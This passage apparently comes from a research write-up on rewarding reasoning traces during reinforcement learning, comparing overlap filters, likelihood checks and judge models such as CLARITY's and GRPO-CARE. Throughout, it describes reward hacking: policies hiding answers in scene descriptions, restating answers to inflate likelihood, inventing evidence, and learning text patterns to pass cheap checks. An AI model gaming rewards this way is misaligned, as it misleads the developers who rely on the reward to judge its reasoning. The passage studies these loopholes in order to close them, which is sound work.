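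The method still has loopholes. The program cleans the reasoning but not the description of the scene, so the policy could put its answer there, although another reward encourages the description to match the video. The program also looks for copies of the model's own answer, but the probability is calculated for the correct line, so reasoning that contains the correct line could escape both the cleaning and the penalty if the model then gives a different answer.

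GPT-5-mini gave the full method an average score of 73.1 out of 100 across visual accuracy, fit with the character and natural conversation. Without this part of the reward, the score was 69.9, almost the same as the 69.8 before reinforcement learning. This part of the reward clearly mattered in that run, but the team removed all of it at once, so the result doesn't show how much the protection against copying contributed, or how much copying there would have been without it.

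The two interpretations of overlap suit different tasks. In a multiple-choice question, a trace has to identify an option, and it will often do so by name. If it names only one option and the answer is another, something has probably gone wrong. When the answer is a line of dialogue, good reasoning would cover the danger in the scene or the character's mood. It doesn't need to contain the line, and reasoning that does may just be a first draft.

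A judge that compares the trace's conclusion with the answer needs the conclusion, but it should be removed before a likelihood check, which measures how well the trace predicts the answer. Otherwise, the trace can make the answer easy to predict just by stating it. In the train example, "the answer is 90 minutes" matches the correct answer but gives no reason for it, and a likelihood check could give it as much credit as the full calculation.

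### Overlap as a filter for a model-based check

Overlap could therefore be more useful for preparing a trace than for scoring it. For multiple-choice questions, a combined check could work like this.

1. An answer check sets aside the wrong answers, as in GRPO-CARE.
2. A program finds the words of every option in the trace and replaces each option with the same blank.
3. A fixed model estimates the probability of the right answer, once with the blanked trace and once with no trace.
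4. The policy earns a bonus if the trace raises the probability by more than a set margin.

The program has to blank every option, because blanking only the chosen one would reveal the choice. Blanking options is also safer than deleting whole sentences. In CESAR's trace about famous people and animals, deleting every sentence that names Hemingway would also delete the evidence about his cats.

Blanking "90 minutes" leaves 60 minutes and another 30 in the calculation for the train journey, which should make 90 the most likely answer. It leaves nothing useful in "The answer is 90 minutes". Blanking the answer should also leave nothing useful in the nonsense sentence about laughter, while CESAR's real trace would keep its description of sharp, rhythmic vocal bursts.

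None of these teams tested this combination, and it would have limits. If the fixed model can already answer the question, no trace can raise the probability of the right answer much, so the check would give little guidance on easy questions. A policy might also generate made-up evidence that makes the right answer more likely. A checker with access to the recording might detect that the described sound is missing, but the description could still lead it to accept the evidence.

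Overlap could also reduce the time added by a judge like CLARITY's. A program could check the end of the trace and accept the output without calling the judge if the end names exactly one option and that option matches the answer. It would call the judge only when the end names several options, names none, or seems to contradict the answer. If this settled 60% of the outputs and the judge's time fell in proportion, CLARITY's 16 or more extra hours would fall to about 6.4 or more.

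The program would make mistakes on endings such as "so it can't be 90 minutes". The policy might also learn to end every trace with its chosen option, just as CLARITY's policy learned to match text patterns. The developer would need to send the judge a random sample of the accepted traces throughout training and stop using the shortcut if the judge began to reject more of them.
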